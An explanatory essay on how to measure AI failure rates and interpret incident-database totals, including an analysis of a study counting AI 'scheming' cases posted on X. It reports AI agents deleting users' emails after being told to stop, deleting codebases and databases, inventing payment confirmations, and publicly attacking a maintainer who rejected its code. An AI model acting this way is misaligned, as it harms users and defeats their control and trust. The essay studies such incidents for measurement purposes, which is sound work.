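The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that events are independent, and it can be very uncertain for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is off by at most about 52 percentage points for 100 events and 5 for 10,000. The error is usually much smaller than this worst-case limit, but 100 events are too few for a precise estimate.

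Clusters break the assumption of independence. In the chatbot example, if all ten episodes had different causes, nine of the 100 failures are singletons and the estimate is 9%. But the company has withdrawn the faulty update, so the 91 failures it caused are little help in predicting what will happen next. If we count by episode, all ten are singletons and the estimate is 100%. That is too extreme after only ten episodes, but it correctly reflects that the company has not yet seen any cause return.

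### Matching the question to the unit and exposure

The table gives a reasonable unit and exposure for several common questions.

| Question | What to count | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a session to go wrong? | Sessions with at least one failure | All sessions |
| How many users run into the problem each week? | Affected users | Users active that week |
| How often does an update break something? | Faulty updates | All updates |
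| Is a robotaxi fleet safer than human drivers? | Crashed vehicles, with the same minimum severity | Miles driven by each group |
| How much repair work will a product need? | Independently fixable flaws | Months of use, with the amount of testing stated |
| How many people may need compensation? | People harmed | None, because the total is enough |
| Will the next failure have a new cause? | Mechanisms seen only once | All independent events examined |

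Repair work has the least satisfactory measure of exposure. A product may have few known flaws because its programmers were careful or because nobody has tested it. Dividing by hours of testing would help, but testers find far more flaws in an hour with a modern AI system than with an older tool.

### Reporting a rate under several units

An organisation that publishes a single rate has chosen a unit for its readers, who may have other questions. It can let them choose with a little more work:

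1. Write down the question, the unit and the exposure before counting, so that nobody can pick the unit that gives the most convenient answer.
2. Give every report an event number, and every event an episode number if it shares a cause with others. Anyone can then recount the same data in another unit.
3. Check that the count and exposure cover the same product versions, dates and places.
4. Calculate the uncertainty from independent episodes, and state the size of the largest one.
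5. Ask a second person to group a random sample without seeing the first person's decisions. If they disagree, give the rate under both groupings.
6. When the rules change, count at least one period under both the old and the new rules.

For the chatbot with a million sessions, the result might look like this. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which treat the episodes and the updates as independent.

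| Unit | Count | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | 10 | 10 per million sessions | 5 to 18 |
| Failed session, without the faulty update | 9 | 9 per million sessions | 4 to 17 |
| Failed session, including the faulty update | 100 | 100 per million sessions | No useful range, because one episode caused 91 |
| Faulty update | 1 | 1 in 20 updates | 0.1% to 25% |

The company should also publish the size of each episode and its reasons for grouping the 91 failures. An outsider who thinks some of them had a different cause can then split the episode and recalculate every row.

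## What published counts of AI incidents measure

The chatbot company could calculate a rate because it knew how many sessions it had run. Nobody knows the total amount of AI use, so articles about AI safety usually quote totals from incident trackers instead. The AIID and AIM totals differ more than tenfold, largely because the two trackers count different things.

### Four trackers, two sets of records

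The AIID numbers incidents in the order editors add them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and they have since passed 1800. The real total is slightly lower because editors retire the numbers of records they find to be duplicates. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards in early November.

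Two other well-known sources reuse the AIID's records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, takes its figure of 362 incidents in 2025 from the AIID. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's incidents. The AIID, Stanford and MIT are therefore not independent sources for a rise in incidents.

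| Tracker | Latest figure | What adds one | Source of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Numbers up to 1618, end of July 2026 | An incident, as an editor defines it | Public reports, checked by editors |
| AIM | About 18,712, early November 2026 | A cluster of news articles about an incident or hazard | News articles, collected by software |
| Stanford AI Index | 362 for 2025, published in 2026 | An incident | AIID |
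| MIT AI Incident Tracker | No separate total, June 2026 | An incident | AIID |

Coverage explains part of the gap between the AIID and AIM. Stanford HAI notes that the AIID's manual method is slow and favours English-language news, while AIM covers many languages.

Much of the rest comes from what AIM counts. Ten of its entries were dated 30 October 2026. Three were hazards: Poland's purchase of military drones, North Korea's plan to build some, and a warning from Elon Musk that AI agents might one day steal cryptocurrency. AIM classed another entry as an incident because an AI agent had guided an injection into a live mouse's brain, although nobody reported any harm. The other six were about harm that had already happened.

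Musk was commenting on the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The theft had its own entry that day, and the total includes both entries. According to the entry about the theft, the thieves used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money, but according to the entry about Musk's warning, human hackers carried out the theft without AI.

One day's entries are too few to estimate what share of the 18,712 involve real harm. The number of entries AIM adds each day is also unclear, because the OECD puts it at around ten in one part of its methodology and 30 in another. The entries for 30 October and the average of 326 incidents a month that Stanford reports both fit the lower figure.

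### Incidents that affected workers

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, a study of AI's effects on workers, Ledford (2025) found 600 relevant incidents in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), with 6,744 news reports attached, but built a set of only 57 from the AI Incident Database (AIID).

Comparing 6,744 with 57 would be a mistake, because the first figure counts articles and the second counts incidents. Comparing 600 with 57 is better but still misleading, because Ledford had to search the two databases differently.

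AIM's software had already tagged the incidents that affected workers, so Ledford selected that tag and accepted the 600 results. About 35% of them concerned future threats. Excluding those to apply a common definition leaves about 390.

The AIID had no such tag, so Ledford searched its 3,545 reports for seven terms, including "hiring" and "worker death". This search found 126 incidents, and Ledford kept the 57 in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace. The results depended heavily on the choice of terms. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" were.

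The fairest comparison is probably between results that nobody had checked by hand, about 390 incidents in AIM and 126 in the AIID. That ratio is about three to one, instead of more than ten to one. If Ledford had checked the 390 and kept the same proportion as in the AIID, about 176 would have remained.

Coverage probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, although duplicate entries and loose tagging in AIM may also contribute. The true difference in coverage could be larger than three to one, because Ledford's AIM search included only American incidents since January 2023, while the AIID search covered the whole database, including an older case about Amazon's recruiting software.

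Popular summaries often put counts of different things side by side. Globaia, a website that catalogues AI failures, cites over 14,000 entries in AIM, over 5,000 in the AIID and over 1,700 in MIT's AI Risk Repository. The AIID figure must be its number of reports, since it had far fewer than 5,000 incidents, and the MIT repository lists kinds of risk rather than incidents.

### The AIID's yearly figures

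Trends are more meaningful within a single database, because what counts as one incident varies less. Stanford reports that the AIID's yearly total rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a 55% increase. Using the same data, Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 already outnumbered those in all of 2024.

These figures depend partly on when the incidents are counted. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the AIID's totals for past years keep changing. If an editor adds a 2024 incident today, the 2024 total goes up. By the time Stanford compared the two years, editors had spent an extra year finding incidents from 2024, so the real increase in documented incidents may be larger than 55%.

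Atherton reports that editors added 108 records between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. Atherton also points out that many new records describe older events, so the rise of about a third in the last period shows the pace of the editors' work.

### Counting incidents from posts on X

Journalists seldom write about an AI agent that deletes a programmer's files. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for such cases in posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

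They define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's users or developers want. They count an incident as "scheming-related" if it shows either covert behavior or the pursuit of such goals, so an agent that openly disobeys an instruction qualifies.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI and a problem or a strong reaction, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
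| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Incidents left after merging duplicates | 698 |

The paper calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but each post only needed to contain an image or a link to a chat. The first model had instructions to keep borderline cases, and about one in 200 posts passed the next stage.

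The total depends heavily on the threshold of 5. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is more plausible than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. They measured agreement using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.70 between two experts and 0.77 between Claude and the experts' combined score. The combined score was easier to match than a single expert's, because combining scores evens out some of each expert's mistakes. Still, both figures are much higher than the kappa of 0.31 that MIT found when two people rated the severity of harm in ten AIID incidents.

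#### What the merging joins

Several posts may be copies of one story, accounts of one event or examples of one behaviour. The researchers wanted to count events, and merged the 895 posts in three stages:

1. Software grouped posts whose summaries used similar words.
2. It joined groups that shared a product and an action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fell within 60 days and their wording was at least slightly similar.
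3. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, apparently with Claude's help.

The first stage mostly finds retellings of the same story. The second comes closer to sorting by behaviour, so it can group accidents that happened to different people. It grouped six cases of Claude deleting data, each involving a different user. The first and last were 67 days apart, but they were linked through the cases between them. The review split the group into six incidents.

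The method worked well for famous cases. For example, 112 posts described an agent that kept deleting a user's emails after the user told it to stop, and the method counted them as one incident.

In a few cases, the review's incident count differs from the number of events. The review counted five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents. The researchers described one post as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up on the same deleted codebase, and a third as a round-up about several tools. The five posts therefore seem to contain only two separate Replit events. The database deletion had also been in the news in July 2025, three months before the study period began.

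Four posts over 11 days about Grok, the chatbot on X, inventing payment confirmations count as one incident. If the confirmations went to different users, that incident combines several events that involve the same behaviour.

Such mistakes probably matter less than the threshold. Merging removed 197 posts, 111 of them about the deleted emails. Even if all 86 other removals were wrong, the total would be 784, or 12% higher. The number of duplicates the researchers missed is harder to bound.

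#### A fivefold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased by a factor of 1.3. More discussion of AI and its problems is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in incidents by itself.

Heavier use of agents could also explain the increase. Companies released several new models and tools for coding agents during those months, including OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents could have risen fivefold without any change in how often agents misbehave per task. People may also have started posting better evidence, so that more posts reached a score of 5.

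Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exposure figures and can't measure changes in the models' tendency to scheme. They also can't always tell scheming from incompetence, since an agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood the request. Their search covered only X, whose users include many programmers, and many X users who see an agent misbehave never post about it.

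#### July 2026

The centre now publishes monthly figures through its Loss of Control Observatory, which UK AISI funds. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) called the pace a record.

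The increase looks less dramatic beside earlier months. The paper's last period, from 9 February to 12 March, also had about ten incidents a day. If the 1,664 incidents run to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 a month, which would make June unusually quiet and put July about a quarter above the earlier average. The comparison with March is rough because the observatory may have changed its method since the paper.

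The British newspaper Eastern Eye reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers who use AI at work, and that the observatory considers its total an underestimate. The total probably does undercount events, but it can still exaggerate a trend if people become more willing to post about them.

AIM also recorded the July figures. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry about more than 300 incidents. It adds one to AIM's total, as does the entry about Musk's warning.

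### Shares instead of totals

One way to avoid the problems with totals is to track each subject's share of news coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts AIM's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that the share of coverage is growing for some themes and shrinking for others, while some get attention only intermittently.

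Shares are useful because they cancel out changes that affect every theme's count by the same proportion. If newspapers publish twice as much about AI, the count for each theme may double while its share stays the same. A change in AIM's software would also cancel out if it affected all the themes proportionally.

A theme's share can fall while its count rises. If privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 records one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, its share drops from 10% to 5% even though its count rises by 50%. According to AIM's home page, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This may mean only that other AI news has grown faster.

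The same problem affects the trends that MIT draws from the AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that failures attributed to a lack of capability or robustness made up a shrinking share of incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. A surge in scams could reduce the share of capability and robustness failures even if their number stayed the same.

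### The AIID's advice to researchers

The AIID's editors warn against many of the ways people use their totals. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have reliable exposure figures and explain how coverage is biased.

The database probably over-represents incidents from wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language news, as well as spectacular events. It probably misses harms inside private organisations, harms to marginalised groups and harms from routine administration. A benefits office that wrongly refuses people for years may attract less attention than one robotaxi that blocks a street. A country with no records in the database may therefore have many incidents but few journalists to investigate them.

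A company's count can also change without any new incidents. If editors have linked 120 incidents to "OpenAI" and another ten to "Open AI", merging the two names raises the company's count from 120 to 130. Editors also correct old labels, some of which they may have applied too freely. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers who count incidents by company to note the date they downloaded the data.

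### Claims the counts can support

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misbehaviour can happen in ordinary use, however incomplete the rest of the data may be. In the highest-scoring case in the study of posts on X, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. The maintainer documented what happened, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which had not told it to do anything like this. The case is evidence that contrived experiments, which critics of research on scheming have blamed for models' misbehaviour, aren't the whole explanation.

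Totals can also serve as rough minimums. The AIID lists 362 incidents for 2025, so even allowing for some overlapping records, people publicly documented a few hundred alleged harms or near harms that year. A government deciding whether AI incidents are common enough to need a reporting system could reasonably rely on that figure.

A trend is more convincing when something outside the database helps to explain it. According to MIT, tools that generate images, video or voices are now involved in around half of the AIID's incidents, after a dramatic rise since 2022. Before then, few people had access to tools that could make convincing fakes cheaply. Some of the increase may reflect journalists' interest in deepfakes. At least some of it is very likely real, but how much is much less certain.

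AIM is most reliable as a measure of media attention. A ministry that wants to know which AI harms the public is hearing about could use AIM's shares without assuming that coverage matches how often the harms occur.

Investigators can also use a sudden rise to decide where to look, before they know what it means. The observatory's staff could check whether many of the 306 incidents in July involved the same product or a recent update. If 100 of them came from one faulty version of a coding agent, its developer could withdraw that version without knowing how many people had used it.
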